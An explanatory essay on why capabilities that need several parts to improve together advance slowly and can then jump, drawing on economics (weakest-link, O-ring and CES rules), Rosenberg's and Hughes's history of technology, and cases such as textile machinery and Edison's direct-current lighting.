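# Why capabilities that need several parts to improve together advance slowly

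## What does the argument claim?

Some abilities exist only when several things are all good enough at the same time. Powered flight, for example, needs lift, power and control, and a machine with only two of them can't achieve it. Such an ability is a composite capability, and the separately measurable things it needs are its parts. According to an argument with roots in economics, engineering, the history of technology and forecasting, composite capabilities advance slowly while all their parts lag together, and can advance fast once only one part is left to fix. If that is right, the past speed of a composite capability is a poor guide to its future speed, because the speed depends heavily on how advanced its parts are relative to one another.

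A video call needs a camera, a microphone, a loudspeaker and an internet connection. On a slow rural line, the picture freezes however good the camera is, so the connection is the bottleneck, the part whose improvement would currently help the whole most. The camera and the connection are complements, because improving one is worth more if the other is also good. Home Wi-Fi and a mobile signal are substitutes, because a strong one can stand in for a weak one. Once the house gets a fast line, the old camera may become the bottleneck, even though it hasn't changed.

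### The premises and the converse

In its barest form the argument runs:

1. The capability needs several different parts.
2. Its weak parts set its level.
3. No part gets far ahead of the others.
4. So each gain in the whole needs gains in all the parts.

The same reasoning also applies when every part but one is ready. Fixing the last part then releases the progress stored up in the others. This stored-up progress is called an overhang.

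The argument has no standard statement and no single originator. The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson give perhaps the clearest modern wording in *Bottlenecks* (2023), where they propose that new technology in an industry requires "simultaneous improvements in the quality of several inputs". In their example, better engine software and safety sensors will not produce a breakthrough in cars unless energy storage, drivetrains and tyre grip improve too. They offer the idea as a partial explanation of weak productivity growth in the United States, and add that fast progress in today's bottlenecks could lead to wider gains.

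The converse, that progress can speed up once the weakest part improves, is an older idea in technology forecasting. Ayres's *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (1987) describes two centuries of invention in which inventors struggle for years or decades against a barrier that everyone recognises. Once they overcome it, "progress can be rapid" until they meet the next one. In this argument's terms, the next barrier is another part that has become the weakest. The argument also has roots in economic history, where Nathan Rosenberg's *Technological interdependence in the American economy* (1983) ties the contribution of a new technology to other, less conspicuous technologies around it.

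The premise that a capability needs several parts is mostly descriptive, though the number of parts can change. In *The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off*, Benzell and Brynjolfsson model an economy in which innovation makes goods more productive but also more complex, so each advance raises the chance that some input is flawed.

The claim that weak parts set the level is a rule about how parts combine. In its strictest form, the weakest-link rule, the whole performs only as well as its worst part. NASA grades the maturity of technologies on a scale of readiness levels that goes up to 9, and its guide for engineers, *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, gives a system the grade of its least ready element, so one element at level 2 puts the entire system at level 2. The guide also accounts for integration, which the three premises leave out. A system whose elements all have high grades still gets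 a lower one if nobody has ever put them together, and a proven element drops to level 5, at least initially, when engineers move it into a new design and a new environment. A part's readiness therefore depends on the system it is going into, and joining the parts may count as another part.

The argument assumes that no part gets far ahead of the others. This is a claim about history, and in any given case it is the premise most likely to be false. It is false for the car in *Bottlenecks*, where batteries hold the car back because the other inputs are far ahead of them. In such cases, progress doesn't require gains in all the parts, and improving the lagging part can be enough.

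### Even front and single lag

Suppose the four parts of the video call (camera, microphone, loudspeaker and connection) are each scored out of ten, and the call's score is the lowest of the four. If all four parts score 5, they form an even front. Raising the camera to 9 leaves the call at 5, and so does raising the microphone and loudspeaker to 9 as well, because the connection still scores 5. If the scores are 9, 9, 9 and 2, there is a single lag, meaning that only one part is behind the others. Each point added to that part then raises the call's score by one, until the part reaches 9 and the front is even again.

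| Scores of the parts | Call at the start | Call after the weakest part (or any one of four equals) rises to 9 | Points needed to bring the call to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| 9, 9, 9, 2 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

The call that starts at 2 performs worse than the other but needs less than half as much work to reach 9. Anyone who uses overall performance to judge which call needs less work will rank them in the wrong order. The problem is worse for a capability that is simply present or absent. If the pass mark is 8, both calls fail, and an outside observer can't tell which one needs six more points on a single part and which needs twelve spread over four parts.

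When a capability is limited by its weakest part, twenty points divided among four parts do the most good as 5, 5, 5, 5, because any other division has a lower minimum. But improving the capability from there requires improving all four parts, since the minimum stays at 5 until every part has risen.

The arithmetic alone also doesn't make an even front slow. Suppose one team can add one point a year to one part. It needs sixteen years to bring the even front to 9, and the call gains a point only every fourth year. The same team needs seven years to fix the single lag, and the call gains a point every year. But if every part has its own team, the even front reaches 9 in four years, while the single lag still takes seven unless the other teams can help with the last part. So the word "slowly" depends on an assumption beyond the weakest-link rule, perhaps that effort is scarce, that the parts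 obstruct one another's progress, or that one part always turns out to be slower than the rest.

Real parts may not follow the strict rule either. The more general idea is complementarity. *Complementarities and Systems* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994) defines a group of activities as complementary if doing more of some of them raises the return to doing more of the rest. Under that definition, improving one part alone may still help, but less than it would if the other parts improved too. Acemoglu and colleagues use the word "simultaneous", but their formal model likewise assumes that a better input always helps, though an uneven set of inputs helps less than an even set with the same average.

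In a harsher case than the weakest-link rule, a lone improvement does damage. Milgrom and Roberts argued that firms elsewhere often gained so little from copying single features of Japanese management because each change on its own may make a firm worse off, even when all the changes together would make it better off. A reform that has to proceed piece by piece can then look like a failure halfway through, and managers may abandon it.

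### Useless alone, or impossible alone?

The claim that the parts "have to improve together" may mean that a lead in one part is of little use until the others catch up, or that one part cannot improve at all until the others do. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but an overhang can exist only under the first, because under the second no part can get ahead of the others.

Ayres's history contains an example of each. At the start of the nineteenth century, Richard Trevithick was among the engineers who made compact high-pressure steam engines possible, and he tried to build a locomotive to haul loads at mines. The engine was too heavy for wooden rails and for the brittle cast-iron rails of the time. Practical railways depended on heavy rolled-iron rails, which John Birkinshaw developed in 1821. The improved engine was therefore of little use on rails until the rails improved too.

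To build an accurate machine tool, a workshop needed good metal, good measuring devices and machine tools that were already adequate. Nobody could improve accuracy far ahead of these inputs, and Ayres describes the industry's early evolution as self-limiting "to a degree".

The feasibility claim comes in several strengths. The strongest version is that one technology cannot exist until another does. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) remark in *General Purpose Technologies* that the transistor could not come before electricity. They are mainly interested in a weaker link, innovational complementarity, where research on one technology yields more once another has improved. Their best illustration is factory layout. When a steam engine drove the machines through belts and shafts, managers had to group the machines close to it. Small electric motors let them put each machine wherever the work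 went best. Managers could have redesigned steam-powered factories too, but they had much less to gain by it.

Milgrom and Roberts model usefulness and feasibility separately. The constraints limit which combinations of changes are possible, and can make one change a prerequisite for another. The payoff includes the extra return from making changes together. A system can have such limits without the extra return, and vice versa.

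The two claims also call for different evidence. The usefulness claim gains support if the whole hardly improves when a single part does, then improves a good deal once the other parts do too. The feasibility claim gains support if a part's own measured performance stalls while the parts around it are stalled, and picks up once they improve. For the weaker version, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggest that economists could in principle estimate the effect from data on research spending and productivity. A part that improved far ahead of the others would count against the feasibility claim but not against the usefulness claim.

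All the parts of a technology would advance at about the same pace if no part could advance alone, but also if any of them could have and nobody saw a profit in trying. Finding that they kept pace therefore does little to show which explanation is right. Baldwin (2014), in *Bottlenecks, Modules and Dynamic Architectural Capabilities*, argues that firms create and capture value at the bottlenecks in large technical systems, which would be reason enough for them not to improve the parts that are already strong.

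The converse requires parts that *can* advance alone. If the feasibility claim held at full strength, no part could get ahead of the others, so there would be no accumulated progress to cause a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review from about 2018 of reasons to expect sudden jumps in AI, discusses a version of the converse under the name "uneven skills". To replace a human driver, a computer needs some minimum ability in every driving skill. By the time its worst skill is adequate, its best (noticing bicycles, say) may be far beyond a person's. Bicycle safety would then leap when driverless cars became common, because bicycle detection had been able to improve ahead of the other skills.

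AI Impacts was not persuaded. One of its objections was that a new technology can be useful without replacing a person all at once, and rarely has to do so. Drivers already used computers to navigate, so the computers' lead in navigation was useful because a human supplied the missing skills. But this does not work for every skill. For example, a driver cannot use the fast reactions of a computer that cannot drive safely.

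## How much does one weak part hold down the whole?

The damage a weak part does depends on what can stand in for it, as a driver does for a navigation computer that cannot steer. Economists express this as a rule for combining parts into a whole. The strictest rule is the minimum. If z₁ to zₙ are the levels of the n parts, the level of the whole is

Y = min(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ)

This is the same weakest-link rule that applies to the video call and NASA's readiness grades. Economists call it the Leontief rule, after Wassily Leontief, who founded the study of how industries use one another's products.

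### Multiplying the parts

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components. It exploded in 1986 because the cold at launch made some of them, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, starts from this accident and proposes a rule under which the parts multiply:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after one worker has done one task. A q of 0.95 may describe someone who ruins the product one time in twenty, or someone who always takes 5% off its value. Kremer's full formula also includes capital, the number of tasks and the output per worker when nothing goes wrong, but these don't change how the tasks combine.

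If ten steps each succeed 90% of the time, all ten succeed together only 35% of the time. At 99% each, they succeed together 90% of the time. The minimum rule would give the first chain 90%, so the product rule gives a much lower score to a long chain of slightly unreliable steps. But under the product rule, improving a single step always helps. Raising one of the ten steps from 90% to 99% lifts the whole from 35% to 38%, while the minimum would stay at 90% until the other nine steps improved too. The same improvement adds more if it comes last, lifting the whole from 82% to 90% when the other nine steps are already at 99%.

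Kremer assumes that the number of tasks is fixed, that one worker does each task, and that workers make mistakes independently. If the ten steps instead always failed on the same occasions, they would all succeed 90% of the time rather than 35%. The number of tasks depends partly on how the work is described. A waiter's job can count as one task with a q of 0.97 or as three (taking the order, serving the food, collecting the payment) with a q of about 0.99 each, and the product is the same either way.

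Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality. A restaurant company can hire more mediocre chefs and serve more dinners, but the extra chefs don't make any given dinner better. Low skill in a few tasks therefore reduces output sharply. If the q of every worker in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, fell by half, output would fall by 75%. The payoff to skill in all the other tasks would also fall by 75%, because good work is worth less on a product that someone else is likely to spoil. For the same reason, a firm whose other workers are all excellent gains the most from one more excellent worker and will pay the most to get one. Kremer's model therefore predicts that people of similar skill end up working together.

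### A rule with adjustable strictness

The third rule, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) average, can be as strict as the minimum or as lenient as an ordinary average. With equally weighted parts, it is

Y = [(z₁^r + z₂^r + … + zₙ^r) / n]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

The CES average raises each part's level to the power r, averages these values, and raises the result to the power 1/r. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution. If the price of one part rises by 1% relative to another, buyers use about σ% less of it relative to the other. As σ falls towards 0, the CES average approaches the level of the weakest part. At σ = 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, it is the geometric mean. This is the nth root of the product of all n levels, so it is closely related to Kremer's product. As σ grows without limit, the CES average approaches the ordinary average, where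 any part can replace any other.

Take four equally weighted parts and an elasticity of 0.5. Then r is −1 and the rule is the harmonic mean:

Y = 4 / (1/z₁ + 1/z₂ + 1/z₃ + 1/z₄)

With all four parts at 1, the whole is at 1. A tenfold gain in one part raises the whole by only 29%, to 4/3.1. Even an infinite gain in that part would raise it by only 33%, to 4/3. Doubling all four parts doubles the whole.

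If one part is at 0.1 and the other three are at 1, the whole, measured by the harmonic mean, is at 4/13, or about 0.31. Improving the weak part tenfold would raise the whole to 1. Making the three strong parts infinitely good instead would raise it to only 0.4. The harmonic mean of four parts can never exceed four times the weakest, so it is a looser constraint than the minimum but still a tight one.

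The table shows how much the argument depends on the elasticity. It starts with all four parts at 0.1 and repairs them one at a time, raising each to 1.

| Parts repaired | Minimum (elasticity 0) | Harmonic mean (0.5) | Geometric mean (1) | Ordinary average (unlimited) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Two | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
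| Three | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the first three repairs together add 0.21 to the whole and the last one adds 0.69. So slow progress followed by a leap does not require the strict weakest-link rule, but it does require an elasticity below 1, at least if one measures progress in proportions. In the geometric mean every repair multiplies the whole by the same 1.78, and in the ordinary average every repair adds the same amount, so there is no reason to expect a leap from the last one.

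These figures are meaningful only if a tenfold gain is well defined for each part. It is for engine power or battery capacity. For "control" in an aircraft, or a skill scored out of ten, the size of a gain depends on the scale, and a different scale would give a different elasticity.

### Moving effort to the weak part

Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, uses the CES rule to ask why the richest countries have more than fifty times the income per person of the poorest. A sock factory needs machines, spare parts, thread, electricity, permits and customers, and a serious problem with any one of them can stop production. Jones treats Kremer's theory as the extreme case in which inputs combine in a Leontief fashion, and he lets the degree of complementarity vary.

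More importantly, people respond to a weak link by moving resources to it. Suppose a manager has four units of effort to divide among four parts, and a part's level is its productivity multiplied by the effort it gets. One part has a productivity of 0.1 and the others have a productivity of 1. If each part gets one unit and the minimum rule applies, the whole is at 0.1. If the manager instead gives the weak part 3.08 units and each of the others 0.31, all four parts are at 0.31 and the whole rises to that level.

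This 0.31 matches the CES example because both figures are harmonic means. Jones proves that when resources go where they are worth most, the whole depends on the harmonic mean of the productivities instead of their minimum. If the elasticity is already 0.5, moving effort this way raises the whole further, from 0.31 to 0.42. In the Leontief case, a very unproductive part still absorbs more than three-quarters of the effort, but it no longer limits the whole to its own productivity.

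This works only if extra effort can produce more of the weak part. A country with an inefficient transport industry can put more trucks and drivers into it. Kremer's assumption that quantity cannot substitute for quality rules out that remedy. It may also be unavailable for some parts of a new technology, because nobody yet knows how to make them good enough, however much they spend.

Jones also includes a feedback loop. Poor electricity supply raises costs in banking and construction, which makes power stations harder to finance and build, so the electricity supply stays poor. Goods that firms buy from one another make up about half the value of all production, and at that share the feedback doubles the exponent on productivity. In a simple version of the model, doubling productivity raises long-run output 2.8-fold without these purchases and 8-fold with them.

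Most of the effect came from the feedback created by purchases between firms. Jones compared a rich country, based on the United States, with a poor one, based on China and India. With an elasticity of 0.5, the income gap was 4.5-fold without these purchases and 26.7-fold with them, an amplification of 5.9 times. Strengthening complementarity by lowering the elasticity from 1 to nearly 0 raised the amplification only from 5.1 to 6.6 times, and in some other scenarios stronger complementarity slightly reduced it. Jones concludes that markets are often quite effective at offsetting weak links.

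Weak links do help explain why no single reform has made poor countries rich, even though a large feedback would seem to imply that one good policy could transform an economy. Jones argues that if a chain has many weak links, repairing one or two does little to strengthen it, as in the first rows of the harmonic-mean column above.

### Ways round a weak part

Substitution is the main objection to the weakest-link rule, and it had an unusually public test in 2022. Germany had been buying about 55% of its gas from Russia, and industry leaders warned that losing it would bring down one industry after another, because without gas there would be no glass, without glass no bottles, and without bottles no medicines. Russia cut deliveries in June and stopped them by September. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) compares what followed with the forecasts, including a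 relatively mild one that Moll and other colleagues had published in March 2022.

Their illustration is a CES rule in which gas has a weight of 1% and everything else has 99%. At an elasticity of exactly 0, a 20% cut in gas lowers national output by 20%, however small the weight of gas. At an elasticity of 1, the loss is 0.2%. At 0.05, which most people would call no substitution at all, the loss is only 2.7%. A little flexibility therefore prevents most of the loss when the scarce input is a small part of the total and the shortage is moderate. It helps much less in a severe shortage. By the same formula, a 50% cut at an elasticity of 0.05 would lower output by about 36%.

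Germany used about 20% less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in previous years. Production in industries that use a lot of gas, such as chemicals and glass, fell by up to 20%, but total industrial production declined only slightly. The economy grew by nearly 2% in 2022 and then shrank a little over the winter. The most pessimistic studies had predicted a loss of 12%. They measured that loss against an economy with Russian gas, which nobody can observe, but it is hard to believe that Germany would have grown by close to 12% with the gas.

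Part of the adjustment was simply replacing the unavailable gas. Germany bought more gas from other countries, including liquefied American gas that arrived through Dutch terminals, and at least one glassmaker switched its melting furnaces from gas to fuel oil.

Other firms removed the weak part from their process. Making ammonia takes a great deal of gas, so producers who needed ammonia could import it ready-made. They still depended on gas, but on gas used abroad. McDonald's had done the reverse in Russia, as Kremer recounts. It could not buy good enough beef there and was not allowed to import it, so it set up its own beef production. McDonald's no longer relied on an unreliable supplier, but it had to run more steps itself, and more could go wrong.

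Producers can also choose a task that doesn't need the weak part. In Kremer's model, those whose workers make more mistakes do best with products that have fewer steps. This fits the tendency of poor countries to make textiles and rich ones to make aircraft. A poor country can earn a living this way, but its weak parts remain weak and it still can't build an airliner. This makes the original capability harder to forecast, because it may never arrive if people lose interest in it.

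A backup can also limit the harm done by a weak part, which contradicts the assumption that quantity cannot replace quality. Kremer mentions the second pilot, who can take over if the first fails. If each pilot performs correctly 90% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail only 1% of the time. If each of the ten steps in the earlier chain had a backup like this, the chain would succeed 90% of the time instead of 35%. This requires someone to notice each failure in time, and a second O-ring adds little protection if the same cold weather stiffens both.

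The case for substitution is strongest for whole economies with time to adjust. A particular furnace may be unable to run without gas, and Moll and colleagues accept that elasticities can be close to 0 at this level. But other firms use other methods, and buyers can buy elsewhere, so the economy-wide elasticity is higher. It also rises with time, since switching fuels may be impossible overnight but easy within a year. A composite capability such as powered flight looks more like the furnace. No amount of lift makes up for having no control, and most of the room for substitution is in choosing the design, before the machine is built.

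### Telling the elasticity from data

Economists can often estimate the elasticity from spending. When a part becomes more plentiful, its price falls and people use more of it. If the elasticity is below 1, the fall in price outweighs the extra use, and the part's share of total spending shrinks. If it is above 1, the share grows, and at exactly 1 it stays the same. In the four-part example, where each part starts with 25% of spending, a tenfold gain in one part cuts its share to 3%. If one part is stuck at 0.1 while the others are at 1, that bottleneck takes 77% of spending.

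Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this test to computers as part of a model of AI and economic growth. Computing power has become vastly cheaper, yet computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, which suggests an elasticity below 1. Computers were also getting cheaper in the late 1990s, but their share rose from about 3.7%, perhaps because firms were still finding new uses for them. The same test run in 2000 would therefore have suggested an elasticity above 1.

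The test also works for shortages. In Moll and colleagues' formula, the loss from an import cut depends on the size of the cut, the input's share of national spending and the change in that share. If gas imports fall by 30% and gas's share rises from 1.2% to 4.8%, the loss is about 1%. Even if the share rose to 20%, the loss would be only about 4%. A forecast of economic collapse therefore implies that the country will soon spend a very large share of its income on gas, and we can judge before the crisis whether that is plausible.

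Many parts of a technology have no price of their own. For these, one can improve a single part repeatedly, hold the rest fixed and measure how the whole responds. With four equal parts and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the first doubling of one part raises the whole by 14%, the second by 8% and the third by 4%. At an elasticity of 1, each doubling adds 19%. At an elasticity of 2, the gains grow from 22% to 28% to 36%. Shrinking gains from improving one part are therefore a sign that the other parts are limiting its effect, provided that the part is measured sensibly.

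Existing estimates are patchy. Studies that Jones and Tonetti cite put the elasticity between capital and labour at roughly 0.3 to 0.7, below 1. For the many separate inputs that firms buy from one another, Jones found little evidence and chose 0.5, halfway between the Leontief and Cobb-Douglas cases. Elasticity can also differ between uses of the same product. A bank can hardly work without computers, but someone who uses a computer for entertainment can watch television or go for a bike ride instead.

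A single measured elasticity may also hide a bottleneck. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection to an argument that a huge increase in remote work would greatly raise output because it could easily replace work that can't be done remotely. The post argues that a high elasticity between the two kinds of work today doesn't rule out a bottleneck. Data from ordinary times mostly record small changes, in which people replace whatever is easiest to replace. A task with no substitute may have little effect on such data until everything around it has grown many times over.

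## Why do parts seldom run far ahead of one another?

When elasticity is low, a weak part limits overall capability, but the elasticity doesn't determine how far behind that part is likely to be. The case for slow progress also depends on something that keeps bringing the parts back to similar levels.

When one part of a capability gets ahead, the lead brings little benefit until the other parts catch up, so money and talent move to the part that is behind. Engineers also can't test or practise with some parts until other parts work. One part can still get ahead, but these forces limit how far and for how long.

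### What a lead is worth

Rosenberg (1969) points out in *The Direction of Technological Change* that a fine amplifier does little good with a poor loudspeaker. He gives an example from the bicycle boom of the early 1890s, when manufacturers began to shape the outside of wheel hubs with a forming tool that worked faster than the drills that bored the inside. They couldn't get the full benefit of the tool until they adopted a drill with an oil channel, which cooled the cutting edge and cleared away the metal chips.

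The CES average quantifies this. Suppose a capability has four equally weighted parts and an elasticity of 0.5, and one part is four times as good as the others. A 1% improvement in the leading part adds only a quarter as much as a 1% improvement in any other part. A developer would still work on the leading part if improving it by 1% cost less than a quarter as much as improving another part by 1%.

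The parts therefore don't have to end up equal. If one part is always ten times cheaper to improve, a developer who spends each dollar where it helps the whole most will let that part get ten times ahead. At an elasticity of 0.2, that part will get only 1.8 times ahead. The more closely a capability follows the weakest-link rule, the closer together its parts should stay.

That calculation assumes that someone plans the lead, but a discovery can also create one unexpectedly. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, Frederick Taylor and his associates showed cutting tools made of a new "high-speed" steel that removed hard metal at 80 to 100 feet per minute, roughly four or five times the previous maximum of 18 to 22 for heavy cuts. Existing machine tools couldn't withstand the strain or run fast enough, so manufacturers had to redesign them. Over the next decade they caught up with the new steel by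 building lathes with heavier beds, stronger feeds and wider driving belts.

### Focusing devices

Rosenberg wanted to know why inventors work on one problem instead of another. In the economic theory of his time, a competitive firm welcomes any reduction in total costs, whether it saves labour, capital or materials. The profit motive could therefore explain why firms looked for improvements, but not which ones they looked for.

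His answer was that most firms want results soon, from the plant they already have, and so they attack "the most restrictive constraint". An imbalance between two parts helps them find it. He called such influences focusing devices because they direct attention to a specific problem. In 1854, for example, Henry Bessemer designed a powerful gun and concluded that it would be unsafe to fire if made of ordinary cast iron. Within three weeks of his trials that December, he had applied for a patent on a better metal, and his search for one led him to the Bessemer process for making steel.

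Strikes and wars also drew attention to lagging parts. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates during the First World War, German chemists perfected a way of fixing nitrogen from the air. The lagging part may therefore be a group of workers or a source of supply as well as a piece of machinery.

The search for a fix often produces more improvement than the imbalance requires. Machine-tool makers trying to keep up with high-speed steel, for example, replaced primitive pulleys with gears that changed speed at the shift of a lever. Rosenberg saw no systematic relation between the size of a problem and the size of the discovery it prompts. The improved part may therefore end up ahead of the others, which helps explain why bottlenecks move.

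Most of his cases are problems that somebody solved, which weakens his evidence. He partly concedes this when he says that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. One exception is body armour, which eventually failed against firearms. A suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without the leg pieces, and by the mid-seventeenth century most infantry wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin. The problem was obvious, but no armourer could solve it at a weight a soldier could carry.

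The problem also has to come to the attention of people who can do something about it. Rosenberg suggests that imbalances prompted less invention on farms than in factories partly because farmers lacked the training to solve the problems they noticed. Many farming problems went unsolved until there were agricultural colleges and specialists in genetics and soil chemistry.

### Parts that need other parts for testing

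The third force extends the earlier feasibility claim to learning, since a lagging part can keep people from finding out how to improve another. Without a stronger metal, for example, Bessemer couldn't safely fire his gun repeatedly to learn how to improve its design. In the thirteenth century, military engineers could regulate the power of a trebuchet, a large stone-throwing machine, quite precisely. But stones of uneven weight and shape still spoiled the aim, which would have hidden the effect of further adjustments to the machine. By 1244, the English royal arsenals were cutting the stones to exact specifications.

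Makers of milling machines had a similar problem around 1900. A. L. De Leeuw, an engineer at one firm, found that the cutters failed long before the machines reached full power. Until someone made stronger cutters, nobody could learn much about how the machines behaved under a full load. Similarly, would-be pilots could not practise control until they had something that flew.

The evidence for this third force is thinner than for the other two. Rosenberg tells the gun and trebuchet stories to show how imbalances prompt invention, not to show that they obstruct testing. The force should be weaker wherever a test rig or simulation can replace the missing part.

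### Hughes's reverse salients

The historian Thomas Hughes, in *Networks of Power* (1983), studied how electricity spread through the United States, Britain and Germany between 1880 and 1930. He used the term "reverse salient" for a component that has fallen behind the rest of a system and holds it back. A salient is a bulge in a military front line. Hughes said in the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve* that he took the image from a college lecture on the battle of Verdun, where the Germans had pushed a dent into the French line and the French concentrated their forces on correcting it.

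Hughes preferred the term "reverse salient" to "bottleneck", which he found "too rigid, too simple". A bottle has one fixed neck, whereas a military front is long and irregular, and parts of it advance while others fall back. Identifying the part that has fallen behind requires looking at the whole line. Hughes thought this was why many successful inventors considered whole systems and not just single devices.

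According to Dedehayir's *Bibliometric study of the reverse salient concept* (2009), a bottleneck may need no repair if people are satisfied with what the system already does. It becomes a reverse salient when they want more from the system than the bottleneck allows. Reverse salients can also be social, such as an organisation or a law, whereas Rosenberg's imbalance mostly concerns machinery.

In *Reading :: Networks of Power*, Spinuzzi (2004) quotes Hughes's view that these lags usually come from "accidents and confluences" that managers don't foresee or can't quickly counter. Once a lag was visible, though, many inventors worked on it. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, an essay on the book, describes inventors working separately on generators, transformers, lamps and motors, and often reaching solutions at about the same time. This is good evidence that effort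 moves to the lagging part, because inventors who chose their problems at random would have coincided less often.

### Spinning and weaving

The standard example of a moving bottleneck is the British textile industry. In 1733, John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which a weaver could send across the loom by pulling a cord. It let one person weave wide cloth and roughly doubled a weaver's output. Several people already had to spin by hand to keep one weaver supplied with yarn, so faster weaving worsened the yarn shortage.

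Spinning took about thirty years to catch up. James Hargreaves built his spinning jenny around 1764, and the early version let one person spin eight threads at once. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented his water frame, which ran on water power and made a stronger thread. Samuel Crompton combined features of both machines in the spinning mule of 1779. Yarn became plentiful, and there were now too few weavers to use it.

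Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but it worked badly and other inventors spent decades improving it. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, but about 100,000 in 1833. In the meantime, manufacturers got more cloth woven mainly by employing more handloom weavers. As in Jones's model, they moved effort to the weak part, weaving, because they couldn't yet improve it.

The bottleneck then returned to spinning, this time because the mules needed skilled operators, who could stop production by going on strike. Rosenberg recounts that during a strike in 1825, Manchester manufacturers asked the engineer Richard Roberts for help, and he invented an automatic mule. In the 1860s the bottleneck became the supply of raw cotton, which the American Civil War had cut off. British firms responded with a burst of new machinery, some of which saved more labour than cotton.

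The order of events supports the theory that people work on the lagging part, but the timing fits less well. Inventors left a pressing problem unsolved for thirty years, and the slow spread of the flying shuttle explains only some of that delay, so the example doesn't show that people fix the lagging part quickly.

### The short reach of direct current

Thomas Edison wanted to sell a complete lighting system, so he had to get several parts right. At first, the filament, the thin strip that glows inside a bulb, burned out too soon. He had a workable lamp by 1879. The generator also needed correction, according to Dedehayir. In 1882 Edison opened the Pearl Street Station in New York's financial district. Its six steam-driven generators weighed 27 tons each and could together light about 7,200 lamps, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Nearly 100,000 feet of underground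 copper wire carried the current across one square mile.

Once the lamp and the generator worked, distance became the limit. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, puts the system's reach at about half a mile from the station, while American Scientist's *Edison's Final Revenge* puts it at about a mile. At either range, the system suited only dense city districts.

The reason is that wires waste some of the power they carry. If a station sends out power P at voltage V through wires with resistance R, the current is P/V and the loss is

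Loss = (P/V)² × R

Doubling the length of the wires doubles their resistance and therefore the loss. A station can compensate with thicker wires, but copper is expensive. Raising the voltage works much better, since ten times the voltage cuts the loss to a hundredth. But Edison's lamps needed a low voltage, and engineers had no cheap way to send direct current at a high voltage and lower it at the customer's door.

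Edison first tried to fix the problem within the existing system. He replaced the two supply wires with three, which doubled the voltage between the outer pair without changing the voltage at each lamp. When the lamps are evenly divided between the two sides, this cuts the loss in wires of the same thickness to a quarter. He also tried storage batteries and different arrangements of generators. Dedehayir and Mäkinen (2008) report in *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap* that these measures helped but did not remove the problem.

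Other inventors got round this problem by using alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second and whose voltage a transformer can raise or lower. On 20 March 1886, William Stanley lit shops and offices in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, with what ETHW's *Milestones: Alternating Current Electrification, 1886* describes as the first practical system of this kind. Stanley admitted that the apparatus was crude, but it convinced him that he could extend the reach of public supply "indefinitely" (quoted in HMDB, a database of historical markers).

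The first commercial alternating-current station was operating in Buffalo by November of that year, according to Westinghouse, which supplied it. *Coordination of Business Organization and Technological Innovation* recounts that the rival firm Thomson-Houston also developed an alternating-current lighting system in the 1880s. So a better solution appeared only about four years after Pearl Street opened.

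Early alternating-current systems could light lamps but still lacked a good motor for factories until Nikola Tesla patented one in 1888. Once the motor was ready, a single network could serve both homes and industry. According to Physics World, the contest between alternating and direct current was over by the time the Niagara Falls plant began operating in 1895.

In some places, the next obstacle was political. London's many local authorities guarded their independence, and the city ended up with many small stations, while Chicago built a few large ones. Both cities had access to the same technology, so an engineer who listed only the technical parts would have expected London to do as well as Chicago.

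The episode shows how forecasters can miss a solution by watching a single part. Anyone in 1885 who followed the price of copper or the design of Edison's cables would have seen slow, modest gains, but the solution came from a different system that needed less from the cables.

### Measuring the gap

Few people have tried to measure how far one part of a system runs ahead of another. Dedehayir and Mäkinen did so for personal computers from 1996 to 2006, using over a thousand data points on games and about 250 on hardware. They compared the speed of new processors and the memory of new graphics cards with the minimums that new games required.

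The games lagged behind the hardware throughout the decade. The gap in processor speed widened until 2003, reaching as much as 2,300 megahertz, and then narrowed, while the gap in graphics memory grew over the whole period. Hardware therefore appears to have run far ahead of games.

The measure exaggerates the divergence, however, because it subtracts one level from the other. Suppose the memory on graphics cards grows from 32 to 256 megabytes while the amount games require grows from 8 to 64. The gap grows eightfold, from 24 to 192 megabytes, even though the cards have four times the required memory at both dates. For anything that improves by doubling, a ratio or a lag in years would be more informative. A minimum requirement is also partly a commercial choice, and many games run better on machines faster than the minimum.

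The study considers the explanation that game makers held back on purpose. A game that needs the newest computer has few possible buyers, so it is more profitable to wait until more people own one. If so, the games were behind, but nobody had much reason to hurry them, because a lagging part attracts effort only if somebody can profit from fixing it. The study even advises developers to compete on something other than technical performance.

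### When someone else pays

Dedehayir and Mäkinen also suspect that forces outside the pair drove the hardware forward. This is plausible for processors, which every office computer needed, but less so for graphics cards, which in those years sold largely to people who played games. A processor maker with millions of office customers can keep improving its product whether or not games catch up.

The main exception is a part that is also useful elsewhere. The first two forces work through the rewards for improving a part, and they apply only if the part has no value outside the composite capability. If it has other customers, they reward every improvement in full, and the part can run far ahead. This produced an overhang in both petrol engines and lithium-ion batteries. Car makers paid for lighter and more powerful petrol engines before aircraft builders had much use for them, and buyers of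 camcorders, phones and laptops paid for better batteries long before electric cars sold in large numbers.

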